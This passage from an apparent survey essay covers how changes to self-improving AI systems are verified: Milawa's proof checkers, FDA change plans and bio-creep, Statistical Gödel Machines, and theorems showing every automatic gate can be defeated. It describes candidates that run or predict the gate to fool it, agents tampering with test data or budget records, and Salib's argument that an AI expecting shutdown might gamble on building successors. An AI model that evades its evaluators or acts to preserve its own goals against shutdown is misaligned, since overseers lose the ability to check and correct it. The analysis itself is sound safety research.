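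The first checker has no rule for turning "*A* or *B*" into "*B* or *A*". A proof has to do it like this:

1. *A* or *B* (already proved)
2. not-*A* or *A* (an instance of a basic rule)
3. *B* or *A* (from lines 1 and 2)

Line 3 uses the cut rule, which combines "*A* or *B*" with "not-*A* or *C*" to give "*B* or *C*". Here *C* is *A*.

The level 2 checker accepts the swap as a single step. Milawa cannot start using that checker until the level 1 checker has accepted a proof of this statement:

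*If the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then φ has a proof by the old rules.*

To prove it, Davis showed how to expand each new kind of step into old ones, as in the three lines above. Mathematical induction extends this from single steps to whole proofs. A command called SWITCH installs the new checker, which then checks the corresponding proof for level 3. Later levels add case splitting and expression rewriting, and level 11 covers all the prover's tactics, the automatic methods people use to find proofs.

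The levels make the work feasible, because proofs that use only elementary steps become enormous. Even with the levels, the full sequence contains 2,700 definitions and 11,600 theorems, and its proof files take up 9 gigabytes. Three computers each checked the full sequence, taking from about 14 to 31 hours. Davis planned the sequence in ACL2, an established prover, and then used Milawa itself to construct the proofs. He calls Milawa self-verifying for that reason, though the simple checker still determines whether those proofs are valid.

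Löb's theorem does not block any of this, because of what each checker has to prove about the next. The greenhouse agent needed to prove that if its successor proves *P*, then *P* is true. Milawa needs only this:

□new *P* → □old *P*

The conclusion is only that an old-style proof of *P* exists, not that *P* is true, so no checker has to prove that its own theorems are true. If level 11 accepts a proof, there is a level 10 proof of the same statement, and so on down to level 1. *Milawa*, the project's web page, explains that people who trust the first checker can trust all the others, because the others accept only formulas that the first also accepts.

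This also limits the improvement. The level 11 checker allows shorter proofs, but only of theorems that the level 1 checker could also establish given unlimited time and storage. Pu and colleagues warn that a change to a system's improvement mechanism may invalidate earlier verification results. Milawa avoids this because each new checker is bound by the rules of the old one, but a system that had to learn something new could not work under such a limit.

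### Trust in the first checker

All the later levels depend on the first one, and Milawa cannot prove that its own logic is sound. People originally had to trust the small core program because they had read it, and trust much larger programs to run it correctly. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, replaced much of that trust with proof. They used another theorem prover, HOL4, to establish that:

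- Milawa's logic proves only true statements.
- Milawa's core, 1,700 lines in the programming language Lisp, implements that logic faithfully.
- Jitawa, a program that they built to run the core, executes it correctly. Jitawa contains 8,200 lines of verified machine code.

They combined these results into one theorem, which states that Milawa's core, when run on Jitawa, proves only statements that are true according to the meaning of Milawa's logic. The theorem covers every possible use of the replacement mechanism, so even someone who designed a new checker to cheat could not get Milawa to accept a false statement. A check that is sound whatever changes are proposed would be very valuable for self-modifying AI, where the proposals may come from a system that nobody fully understands.

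The theorem does not cover everything that has to work. A 200-line C program, which nobody had verified, allocates memory before the verified code starts. The theorem is about machine code running on a mathematical model of part of the x86 instruction set, so a faulty processor could still produce a wrong answer. People also have to trust HOL4. Some outside trust is unavoidable because, by Gödel's result, a consistent system like Milawa cannot prove its own consistency, let alone its soundness.

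Milawa is still the best evidence that a program can safely make deep changes to itself. Ten times in a row, it replaced the component that judged all its later changes, and the last replacement was as well justified as the first. A series of test scores could not have provided that assurance. But Davis chose the changes, and the property they had to preserve was exact, since a proof either follows the rules or doesn't.

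Designers could give the greenhouse agent a rule like Milawa's. It would install new software if it could prove that every proof the new version accepts has a counterpart that the present verifier accepts. The upgrade that Löb's theorem blocked would now pass, since both versions use the same theory and verifier. But the agent would no longer be proving that the new software is good for the plants. That conclusion would depend on the designers' decision to trust *T*. If the new version had learned something about tomatoes that does not follow from *T*, some of its proofs might have no counterpart, and the rule would then reject it. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate can accept every improvement and nothing else. A rule like Milawa's rejects some improvements in order to accept nothing else.

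### Whether an agent would keep its goals, or change at all

A successor can reason flawlessly and still pursue the wrong goal. Preventing this requires both of Everitt, Filan and colleagues' conditions for harmless self-modification. The agent must foresee the effects of modifying itself, and it must judge them by its present goals. Suppose the greenhouse agent values healthy plants and could install a version that gives itself a perfect score whatever happens to them. If it judges the future by the goals it will have then, it will rate this change as excellent. If it judges by its present goals but ignores how the change will affect its behaviour, it might install the new version for a minor reason such as saving memory.

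An agent that meets both conditions has a reason to protect its goals, but it may not be able to. It would have to foresee how a more capable successor will behave, which is the problem that Vingean reflection raises. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Peter N. Salib argues from this that most AI systems capable of improving themselves would have good reason not to, since a more capable successor could threaten them just as a more capable AI could threaten people. Many accounts of AI risk assume that such systems would improve themselves, because greater ability helps with almost any goal.

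Salib gives two reasons why an AI may fail to pass on its goals by copying them into its successor. First, suppose an AI's programmed objective counts only the paperclips it makes itself. A successor with a copy of that objective would count only its own paperclips, so it would do better by taking the original's steel. The two could share a single score instead. Second, training may have left the original with goals that differ from its programmed objective. It might have come to value collecting steel, while the successor discovers that aluminium paperclips are cheaper. To pass on its actual goals, the original would have to find them in its own neural network, and people have not worked out how to do that.

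Salib then asks which of three abilities an AI would acquire first: recognising this danger, improving itself, or aligning a successor with its own goals. He expects them to arrive in that order, because understanding that a better system might have other goals seems to take less skill than building one, and building one seems to take less skill than building one with particular goals. If the AI recognises the danger first, it waits until it can align a successor. If it learns to align successors first, it can improve itself as far as possible straight away, which is dangerous for people if its goals conflict with theirs.

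Salib's argument is weakest at the step from recognising a danger to acting on it. He notes that GPT-4 can readily explain the arguments for existential risk from AI, yet STOP used GPT-4 to improve its own code. GPT-4 was answering requests rather than protecting interests of its own, so this does not refute Salib's argument about systems with strong goals, but it suggests that self-improvement can begin in systems to which the argument does not apply.

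Even an AI with strong goals would not always refuse to build a successor. Suppose it expects to achieve 20% of what it values by staying as it is, all of it with an aligned successor, and none of it with a misaligned one. It then does better on average by building the successor whenever the chance of alignment is above 20%. An AI that is already doing well has more to lose, so it would need better odds. A system that expected people to shut it down soon would have almost nothing to lose and might accept very poor odds.

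Competition could push in the same direction, since an AI that held back might lose out to one that didn't. Salib replies that AI systems may be better than people at agreeing to hold back, and cites findings from algorithmic game theory. Programs that can prove things about each other's code can use a version of Löb's theorem to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each would otherwise gain by betraying the other. This cooperation depends on such proofs, and nobody can yet prove much about how a large neural network will behave.

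## Statistical approval of repeated changes: medical software and the Statistical Gödel Machine

A gate doesn't need proofs if it tests each candidate on enough data. Test results are sometimes wrong, so the gate must also limit how often that happens over a whole series of changes. Regulators of medical devices already face this problem, because diagnostic software can keep learning from new patients after it reaches the market.

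### Changes agreed in advance

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) discusses devices such as ContaCT, which looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist when it suspects one. In its manufacturer's evaluation, ContaCT flagged 87% of the scans with a blockage (its sensitivity) and cleared 89% of the scans without one (its specificity). Training it on more scans might raise both figures. But a manufacturer generally has to apply again to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness.

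A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise future changes together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what a plan should contain. The current version, which the FDA issued under the same title in August 2025, has the same three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
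- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission. Under the 2024 version, the manufacturer should set its acceptance criteria before testing and keep test data away from the people developing the model. If a change fails, it should record the failure and leave the change out. It may test again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable, but every retest gives a bad change another chance to pass by luck.

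The FDA will also consider plans in which software installs its own updates, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far those updates can go. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission, so a manufacturer can't loosen its own tests. This advice is non-binding, and each manufacturer proposes its own statistical tests, but the FDA recommends comparing every new version with both the original device and the last modified version. Simulations by Feng and colleagues show what can go wrong when a manufacturer makes only one of those comparisons.

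### How approved changes can make a device worse

No finite amount of data can show that two versions are exactly equally good, so a test that a new version is "no worse" has to tolerate a small shortfall, called the margin. If each version only has to come within the margin of the one before it, quality can fall a little with every approval. Statisticians who study drug trials call this form of drift bio-creep.

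In a 2021 study in *Biometrics*, Feng and colleagues simulated several approval policies, running each simulation 50 times. They counted a new version as acceptable if neither sensitivity nor specificity fell by more than 5 percentage points and at least one of them improved. In one simulation, each candidate was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated between candidates. Two such changes in a row would lower both measures by 1.25 points.

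In another simulation, the candidates improved for 15 time steps and then alternated between getting worse and getting better, ten steps at a time. The table, from the 2019 version of the study, gives the average specificity and sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

| Policy | Candidates that gradually decline | Candidates that improve, then fall and rise |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.7% / 78.8% | 69.7% / 69.7% |
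| Compare with the last approved version | 71.9% / 71.5% | 80.1% / 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.8% / 77.9% | 74.9% / 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version, with a limit on errors | 78.1% / 77.8% | 79.9% / 79.9% |

When candidates gradually declined, comparing each one only with the last version let each measure fall by about 7 points. Each new version really was acceptable compared with the one it replaced, so a more accurate test would have approved the same changes. Comparing with the original prevented this decline, but worked badly when candidates first improved and then got worse, because a version could lose most of the earlier gains and still pass.

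The FDA's two comparisons together would catch both patterns, but they would still miss some declines. A device could improve well beyond the original and then decline towards it in small steps, each within the allowed margin of the previous version. The safest policy in these simulations therefore compares a candidate with every version approved so far.

### Why strict error limits slow later approvals

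Chance errors remain even when a candidate is compared with more versions. A test at the usual 5% level wrongly approves an unacceptable candidate up to 5% of the time, and software companies can submit many candidates. Feng and colleagues therefore limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps.

Their policy treats this limit as an allowance. Opening a test uses part of it, and that part becomes available again when the test leaves the window. When little of the allowance remains, each new test has to be stricter, so a candidate needs a larger improvement or more data to pass. With an endless window, none of the allowance is ever restored, and eventually almost nothing passes. Statisticians call this alpha-death, after α, the symbol for the error probability a test allows.

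In Feng and colleagues' simulations, the main drawback of the error-limited policy was that it delayed improvements. When a developer retrained the same model on growing data, the policy finished with a sensitivity of 95.2%, close to the 95.8% from approving every change. But its average sensitivity over the whole run was 82.5%, compared with 92.2% for approving every change, so patients would have spent much of that time with a worse version.

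Controlling errors only within a limited window avoids alpha-death, but it is a weaker guarantee. A policy that allows an expected 0.2 bad approvals per window allows about two over ten windows, and the total keeps growing for as long as the policy runs. Feng and colleagues concluded that their policies could not control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggested that experts might analyse the device thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

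### Replacing the proof with a test

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, October 2025, revised 2026) applies statistical approval to self-improving systems in general. Like the original Gödel machine, the Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) must justify each change before making it, but the justification can be statistical evidence instead of a proof.

Wu and colleagues present their guarantee as a combination of established tools. They credit Feng and colleagues, as well as high-confidence policy improvement, which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015. That method gives probabilistic guarantees about updates, including repeated ones, to a learning agent's policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions.

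The designers of an SGM choose a score *U*, such as the average share of programming tasks that a version solves. For attempt *k*, the gain is

*μ*ₖ = *U*(candidate) − *U*(incumbent)

The gate assumes that *μ*ₖ ≤ 0 unless the data are strong enough to reject this null hypothesis. Accepting a candidate that is exactly as good as the incumbent therefore counts as a mistake. This is stricter than requiring the candidate to be "no worse, within a margin", and it prevents bio-creep in the score, because if every new version really scores higher than the one before, the latest must score higher than all earlier versions.

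Each attempt goes as follows:

1. The system proposes candidates and can compare them on development data as often as it likes.
2. It selects one candidate and freezes it, along with the incumbent, the score and the test.
3. The gate reserves an error allowance αₖ before it sees any of the new data.
4. It runs both versions on newly drawn tasks and records the difference in score on each.
5. It installs the candidate if the test rejects the null hypothesis at level αₖ. Otherwise the incumbent stays. The allowance is gone in either case.

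Step 4 must use new tasks, because choosing the candidate with the highest score also favors lucky candidates. Suppose 100 candidates each have a true success rate of 50%, and the system tests each one on a separate random sample of 200 tasks. The highest score will typically be around 59%.

The test must also be conditionally valid, meaning that a candidate no better than the incumbent has at most an αₖ chance of passing, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The system can then use what it learns from its failures to choose its next candidate without weakening the guarantee.

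One valid test works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and, before each task, bets a fixed fraction of the money that the candidate will do better than the incumbent. If the candidate is no better, the odds never favour the gambler, so the chance of ever reaching 40 dollars is at most 1 in 40. A gate with an error allowance of 2.5% can therefore accept the candidate as soon as the gambler has 40 dollars. The gate can check after every task and stop early, which would inflate the error rate of an ordinary test.

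### The error budget and its proof

The gate divides a total error budget δ among all the attempts. One suitable division is

αₖ = δ / [*k*(*k* + 1)]

With a 5% budget, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83%, the third 0.42% and the twentieth 0.012%. Since 1/[*k*(*k* + 1)] equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), the first *K* allowances add up to δ × [1 − 1/(*K* + 1)]. This is always less than the total budget δ, so nobody has to decide in advance how many attempts there will be. Dividing the budget equally among 100 attempts would require that decision, because it would leave nothing for a 101st.

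The proof that the budget works is short. Let *H*ₖ be the event that candidate *k* is no better than the incumbent, and *A*ₖ the event that the gate accepts it. Conditional validity makes the probability of both at most αₖ. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So

P(at least one bad acceptance) ≤ P(*H*₁ and *A*₁) + P(*H*₂ and *A*₂) + … ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … ≤ δ

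As with any error budget, the attempts do not have to be independent. If the scoring method stays the same and the system changes only when the gate approves, there is at least a 95% chance that the incumbent's true score never falls.

This holds however the candidates are produced, so the component that proposes them can change too. But it holds only if candidates cannot rewrite or bypass what Wu and colleagues call a protected verification layer. This layer contains the evaluator, access to the confirmation data, the test code and the record of the remaining budget. A restart must not reset the count of attempts, because that would give the system a new budget.

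### What a certificate costs

Wu and colleagues give a number of paired observations that is enough for a simple fixed-sample version of the test. One paired observation is the difference between the two versions' scores on the same task. If the true gain is *m* and designers accept a probability β of missing it, the test needs

*n* > (2/*m*²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

For a gain of 2 percentage points (*m* = 0.02), a 5% error budget and an 80% chance of recognising the improvement (β = 0.2), the formula gives about 51,000 paired observations for the first attempt and about 91,000 for the twentieth. All twenty attempts together take about 1.6 million. These sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary, so a better test may need fewer observations.

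The shrinking allowance accounts for little of this, since even the thousandth attempt would need only about 144,000 pairs, less than three times as many as the first. The size of the gain matters far more. If the gain halves to 1 point, the first attempt needs about 203,000 pairs. If a self-improving system's gains get smaller over time, as STOP's did, each one would be harder to certify than the last, even with an unlimited error budget.

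A paired observation can also take much more computation than running two programs on one task. Wu and colleagues distinguish between certifying a trained model and certifying the procedure that trained it. A procedure's results vary from one training run to the next, so a single paired observation requires a complete run of the old procedure and another of the new one. Tens of thousands of such pairs would be infeasible for a large model. Yet a system would need to certify changes to training procedures to show that it had become better at improving itself.

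If the amount of data per attempt cannot grow, later attempts are less likely to detect a real improvement. Wu and colleagues calculated this for an artificial case with a gain of 0.10 and at most 512 observations. Their betting test accepted the improvement 28.7% of the time when the allowed rate of false acceptances was 5%, but only 4.6% of the time at the smaller rate allowed for the tenth attempt. With that smaller rate and the same amount of data, no test could have accepted the improvement more than 14.6% of the time.

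They also prove that under certain conditions, including a fixed limit on how strong the evidence from one attempt can be, the gate will almost surely accept only finitely many changes. For 512 observations, their bound on the expected number of accepted changes is far too large to predict when a real system would stop improving.

### What the experiments found

In the main controlled experiment, the system adjusted a program that estimates the area under a curve by cutting it into intervals. Wu and colleagues scored each setting by how many of 36 problems the program solved within an error tolerance. They knew every setting's true score, so they could identify every mistake. Each run lasted 40 rounds, and they made 2,000 runs with each gate. With a tolerance of 10⁻³, the results were:

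| Gate | Runs with at least one non-improving change | Average final score | Paired evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening on eight pairs, then adoption | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screening, then a new test at the 5% level | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screening, then the SGM's test | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Every run in that 76.5% included a change that made the program worse, not just one that made no difference. But the confirmation test with no shared budget also made no errors, and it used slightly fewer resources than the SGM. The benefit here came from collecting more evidence on new data, so the experiment doesn't support the shared budget in particular.

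At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, screening alone made no errors in 2,000 runs and reached the same final score as the SGM. At a different tolerance, the same program and gate produced errors in three-quarters of the runs, so the first result alone could have misled someone into concluding that eight pairs were enough.

Wu and colleagues also simulated candidate changes, some helpful, some harmful and some with no effect. The SGM accepted at least one bad change in 0.15–0.20% of runs, compared with 3.35–3.95% when every attempt had its own 5% test. Nearly all of the difference came from changes with no effect. The SGM missed more real improvements and ended with a lower score in all four settings. In the two settings with small gains, its final score was about a quarter of the score reached with separate tests.

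In these simulations, the budget gave very little protection from harm and had a large downside. A developer who could easily reverse a useless change might sensibly choose the separate tests. The case for the budget is stronger when a single bad change could do lasting damage, or when the series is so long that separate 5% tests would eventually let a harmful change through.

The experiment closest to real machine learning used ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier, then trained three copies further with different learning rates, which control how much the weights change at each training step. They chose the copy that did best on development data. The gate then ran its confirmation test on 25,000 images drawn at random, with repeats, from a separate pool of 49,968.

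The candidate was right and the incumbent wrong on 3,941 of these draws, and the reverse was true on 954, a gain of 11.9 percentage points. The gate installed the candidate as the new incumbent. Three more copies, trained from this new incumbent, produced a second candidate that scored 0.43 points higher than it on development data. On the confirmation draws, the second candidate was right and the incumbent wrong 401 times, and the reverse was true 405 times, so the gate rejected the second candidate.

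In a final check on 12,804 other images, the original classifier scored 65.4%, the adopted one 77.35% and the rejected one 77.39%. The rejected candidate was probably harmless, and possibly a tiny improvement, but the evidence did not justify installing it. An ordinary 5% test would have rejected it too. Two attempts show that the procedure can run from start to finish with a real classifier, but they are too few to show that its error rate stays below 5% over a long series.

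The revised paper also treats earlier learning experiments as exploratory, because in several cases the recorded statistical bounds did not support the acceptances shown in the graphs.

### Reusing the same test data

The SGM needs a new sample for each attempt. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, propose a gate that can use one validation set for any number of changes. Their two-gate rule accepts a new model only if it meets both of these conditions:

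- Its error rate on the validation set is lower than the incumbent's by at least 2ε + τ.
- It belongs to a family of models whose capacity is at most *K*, a limit that the designers set before anyone sees the validation data.

Capacity measures how flexible a family of models is. One common measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples for which the family can produce every possible combination of yes-or-no labels. A family with unlimited capacity can fit any training data perfectly, including the errors in it, so a good fit is no evidence of accuracy on new examples. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps its general guarantees of learning if and only if the capacity of the models it can reach has a limit. They call the conflict between better immediate performance and reliable learning a "utility-learning tension".

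The capacity limit also makes the validation set reusable. The designers choose ε so that, with high probability, the measured error rate is within ε of the true one for every model in the family at once. When this holds, the incumbent's true error rate may be up to ε lower than measured and the candidate's up to ε higher, so a measured improvement of 2ε + τ guarantees a true improvement of at least τ. Because the bound covers every model the system could propose, the probability of failure does not increase with the number of changes.

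This solves the problem of the shrinking allowance, but it requires too many validation examples to be practical for large neural networks. Leaving out constants, ε is about √(*K*/*n*) for *n* validation examples. With a capacity of a million, which is small for a modern network, an ε of 1 percentage point would require about ten billion examples. The rule also confines the system to the family the designers chose at the start, much as Milawa's first checker limited all later ones.

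Wu and colleagues describe two frameworks from 2026 that take the statistical approach further. SEA, which Biswa Sengupta published in July, is a broader design for AI agents that includes a fixed error budget and tests that allow early stopping. One of its components is based directly on the SGM. Safe Harness, which Qianshu Cai and colleagues published in September, provides guarantees for runs of limited length and distinguishes two reasons why improvement may stall. A system may fail to generate better candidates, or it may generate them but lack the data to certify them, and more testing helps only in the second case.

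### What the guarantees leave out

A certificate covers only the declared score. Given tasks like those Roesner and Kohno planted and a large enough sample, the gate would install the instruction to skip website security checks. This would not count as an error, because the score really would improve.

Averages can also hide rare disasters. Suppose a change raises the success rate by 2 points but makes the agent delete a user's files once in every 10,000 tasks. A sample of 51,000 tasks would include about five deletions, and each would count in the score as just one failed task.

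Designers could add a separate safety test, but if a system already rarely deletes files, they can't keep showing that each version is safer than the last. If they require only that each version be no worse than the last, within a margin, small declines in safety can again add up through bio-creep. A fixed limit on the failure rate avoids this. If the total chance of a wrong approval is capped at 5% across all attempts, showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,700 trials without a failure on the first attempt and about 9,000 on the twentieth. That many trials is practical for failures that testers know how to provoke and recognise, but it doesn't address failures they haven't thought of.

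All of these guarantees also assume that the test data represent the conditions in which people will use the system. Feng and colleagues simulated versions whose relative quality kept changing over time. Their error-limited policy ended with a sensitivity and specificity of about 63%, compared with 77% for never updating, because bad candidates looked good when tested. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) likewise states that this kind of error control works only if the data are independent and come from the same distribution throughout.

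Self-improving systems may cause such shifts themselves, since people will probably give a more capable agent harder and more varied work. According to Wu and colleagues, SEA comes with no proof that its components remain safe together when the system's own changes alter the data. They also do not think that dividing time into periods, each with its own error budget, is enough.

The procedure for approving changes has to stay outside the self-modification process. Milawa could replace its proof checker on the basis of a proof. An SGM can't justify replacing its evaluator by testing, because a new evaluator changes what the scores mean, and a higher score under the new evaluator is no evidence that the evaluator is sound. Wu and colleagues require a separate argument for any such change, just as the FDA generally requires a new submission when a manufacturer wants to change its plan.

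Keeping the gate fixed also requires computer security. The union bound offers no protection if a candidate can read the confirmation tasks in advance or edit the record of the budget. An agent that writes and runs code on the same machines as its evaluator could plausibly do either, and the SGM's guarantee rests on the assumption that somebody has prevented this.

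## What an automatic check cannot decide

A candidate can also defeat a gate without tampering with it, by running the gate or predicting its verdict. Moser and colleagues prove that every fully automatic gate misjudges some candidate of this kind.

### A candidate that runs the gate

In their model, the agents and the gate are all computer programs. The gate receives the code of the incumbent and the candidate, and it must always finish with a verdict. The true score depends on what the programs do, and it doesn't have to be possible to calculate. In the simplest version, a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and it scores 0 otherwise. No general method can calculate even this score, because a program that is still running might stop later or run forever.

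Suppose the incumbent outputs 0, so its score is 0. The candidate has these instructions:

1. Run the gate on the incumbent and this program.
2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

If the gate accepts this candidate, the candidate scores 0, which is no improvement, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects it, the candidate scores 1, which is a real improvement, so the gate is not complete. The candidate needs a copy of its own code for the first step, and Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, guarantees that such a program exists.

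The same argument applies to any score that depends only on a program's behaviour and can take two values, one better than the other. The success rate on a benchmark is one example. In principle, a coding agent could submit a patch that runs the company's automated reviewer on the patch's own code and works properly only if the reviewer rejects it.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's 1953 theorem. Rice showed that if some programs' behaviour has a property and other programs' behaviour doesn't, no program can decide for every program whether its behaviour has that property. Scoring higher than a fixed incumbent is such a property. Their proof adds an explicit recipe for building a candidate that defeats a given gate, and they extend the recipe to cases that Rice's theorem does not cover. They have also written their three main theorems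 in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

### Search, chance and secrecy

Moser and colleagues also show that no search program can return a real improvement every time the list of proposals contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the proposals. Such a program could have been enough for a developer who doesn't need a verdict on every candidate. To prove this, they construct a generator whose first proposal outputs 0 if the search program picks it and 1 if it doesn't. All the other proposals are copies of the incumbent. The search program therefore either picks the first proposal, which is then not an improvement, or misses the only improvement on the list.

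Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins and gives the wrong verdict at most a third of the time on any candidate. If it always finishes, it can flip only finitely many coins on each candidate. An ordinary program could then try every possible sequence of flips and return the more likely verdict. That program would be a perfect gate without randomness, which the first theorem rules out.

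Keeping the gate secret makes it harder to build the candidate that defeats it, but that candidate still exists. A proposer can also learn to predict a secret gate from which candidates it has accepted and rejected. Secrecy can still be worthwhile, since a developer cares about the candidates that are actually proposed, but it only protects against a particular proposer and is not a guarantee.

These theorems show that every automatic gate misjudges some candidate, but a particular gate may never encounter such a candidate. They don't apply to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a program in the model's sense. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on judgment from outside the loop. However, the theorems don't show that people would judge well, and a reviewer who only reads the automatic gate's results would add little.

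### What a proof-based gate has to miss

An automatic check can still be sound, meaning that it never accepts a bad change. A check that accepts a change only with a valid proof of improvement always finishes, and it is sound if its axioms are true, but it must reject infinitely many good changes.

A computer could list everything such a gate would ever accept by working through all possible proofs in order of length, but no computer can list all the real improvements. If the incumbent runs forever, a candidate that outputs 1 is an improvement only because the incumbent never does, and no program can confirm this for every incumbent that runs forever. Everything on the gate's list is a real improvement, so some real improvements must be missing from it. The number missing must be infinite, because a programmer could complete the list by adding any finite number of missing improvements.

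The Gödel machine would therefore miss improvements even with true axioms, unlimited time to search and no obstacle from Löb's theorem.

### Time limits, and drift within them

A gate can be both sound and complete if it can always finish measuring the score it uses. Suppose it runs each program for at most *T* steps, considers a fixed number of candidates, and limits the time spent generating each one. A program's timed score is 1 if it outputs 1 within *T* steps. The gate can then run every candidate and choose one with a higher timed score than the incumbent. On this score, the gate is sound because it chooses only improvements, and complete because it finds one whenever the candidates it considers include one.

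The self-referential candidate now runs out of time and scores 0. It would have to run the whole gate before producing an output, and the gate takes more than *T* steps because it runs candidates for up to *T* steps each.

Developers already use timeouts and finite numbers of candidates, so this positive result is closer to practice than the impossibility theorems are. But the guarantee covers only the timed score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the timed score rises every time and the true score falls every time. With eight tasks and four updates, it looks like this:

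| Version | Tasks solved in time | Tasks solved too slowly | Tasks failed | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| After update 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each update makes one slow solution fast and breaks another slow one. The gate can't detect the break, because a solution that arrives after the time limit already counts as no solution. Every verdict is correct by the gate's own measure, and no candidate is trying to deceive it. Unlike in bio-creep, the measured score never falls, so comparing each candidate with every earlier version would not help.

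Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the short time limit for routine decisions and occasionally re-testing with a much longer one. In their example, a long enough test would give the original a score of 8 and the latest version a score of 4. Re-testing after every second update would catch the decline when the true score had fallen only to 6, and a developer who had kept the original could go back to it. However, the longer limit has to exceed the time the slow solutions take, and the same construction works against any finite limit. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the re-testing schedule. Their example proves that drift is possible with a perfect timed gate, but not that it is common.

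### Finite risk and endless improvement

A developer could also accept that the gate will make mistakes and try to limit them. Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, asks whether a gate can do this over an endless series of changes. Let *f*ₙ be the probability that the gate accepts candidate *n* if it is unsafe, and *t*ₙ the probability that it accepts candidate *n* if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions:

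*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + … is finite

*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + … is infinite

The first condition limits the total risk, much as an error budget does. The second requires the gate to keep accepting useful changes indefinitely. Scrivens claims that no gate can meet both if it classifies candidates by features that safe and unsafe ones share. The theorem comes from a companion paper, and the paper reporting the experiments repeats the proof. Both are preprints by a single author, so the theorem's exact assumptions are worth checking.

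The proof uses a standard inequality to show that *t*ₙ ≤ *C* × *f*ₙ^β, where β is less than 1 and *C* depends on how different safe and unsafe candidates look to the gate. When the gate becomes stricter about unsafe candidates, it must also accept fewer safe ones. The theorem then needs these assumptions:

- Any set of features that a safe candidate might have, an unsafe one might have too.
- The difference between the two groups, as measured by a quantity called Rényi divergence, is finite and the same at every step.
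- The risk falls at least as fast as *c*/*n*ᵖ, for some constant *c* and some *p* greater than 1.

The last assumption matters more than Scrivens's summary suggests. Suppose the gate gives each candidate a noisy safety score that averages 0 for unsafe candidates and 1 for safe ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Let the risk for the *n*th candidate be *f*ₙ = 0.03/*n*², which adds up to just under 5%. Even if every candidate were safe, the best possible gate would accept an average of only about 0.5 candidates over the infinite series.

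The same gate could divide its 5% risk differently, spreading 2.5% evenly over the first 600 candidates, 1.25% over the next 8,000, 0.625% over the next 170,000, and so on. If every candidate were safe, it would accept about one per block on average, and because the blocks never end, the expected number of useful changes is infinite. The total risk is still finite, so this gate meets both of Scrivens's conditions. It does so only because the risk per candidate falls more slowly than the theorem assumes.

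This gate would still be useless in practice because the wait for each useful change soon becomes very long. Scrivens's limit for finite series is therefore more informative than the claim of impossibility. With the same noisy score and a total risk twenty times larger, at 1, no gate can accept more than about 15 safe candidates out of 500 on average.

### Eighteen classifiers and a distance check

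Scrivens's main experiments use a 240-parameter neural network to steer a simulated robot around three obstacles. Each candidate is a copy of the network with small random changes to its parameters, and it counts as unsafe if the robot enters an obstacle. About 19% of the candidates were safe.

One gate, a classifier trained once at the start, accepted 42% of safe candidates and 37% of unsafe ones. A version that was retrained regularly accepted nothing after step 42. A third gate accepted unsafe candidates more often than safe ones. The other fifteen gates combined standard classification methods with different descriptions of the parameters. One of them, a deep network, classified all its training examples correctly, but over the run its false-acceptance rates added up to 52 and its correct-acceptance rates to 66.

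Scrivens counts all eighteen as failures, but the fifteen classifiers were bound to fail the first condition. They kept the same acceptance thresholds throughout, so any false-acceptance rate above zero, even one in a billion, would add up to infinity. The results still show how hard it is to tell from a network's parameters whether the robot will hit something. Scrivens also tested methods that could run each candidate through the full safety test, and two of these accepted safe candidates and no unsafe ones. This is unsurprising because the test defined which candidates were safe, but it suggests that the classifiers failed for lack of information.

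Scrivens instead proposes accepting a candidate only if its parameters are within a distance *m*/*L* of those of a network already known to be safe. Here *m* is the robot's smallest distance from an obstacle under the safe network, and *L* is the most that the robot's path can shift per unit of change in the parameters. With *m* = 0.326 and *L* = 44.57, the permitted distance was about 0.007. The check accepted all 500 candidates, and none was unsafe.

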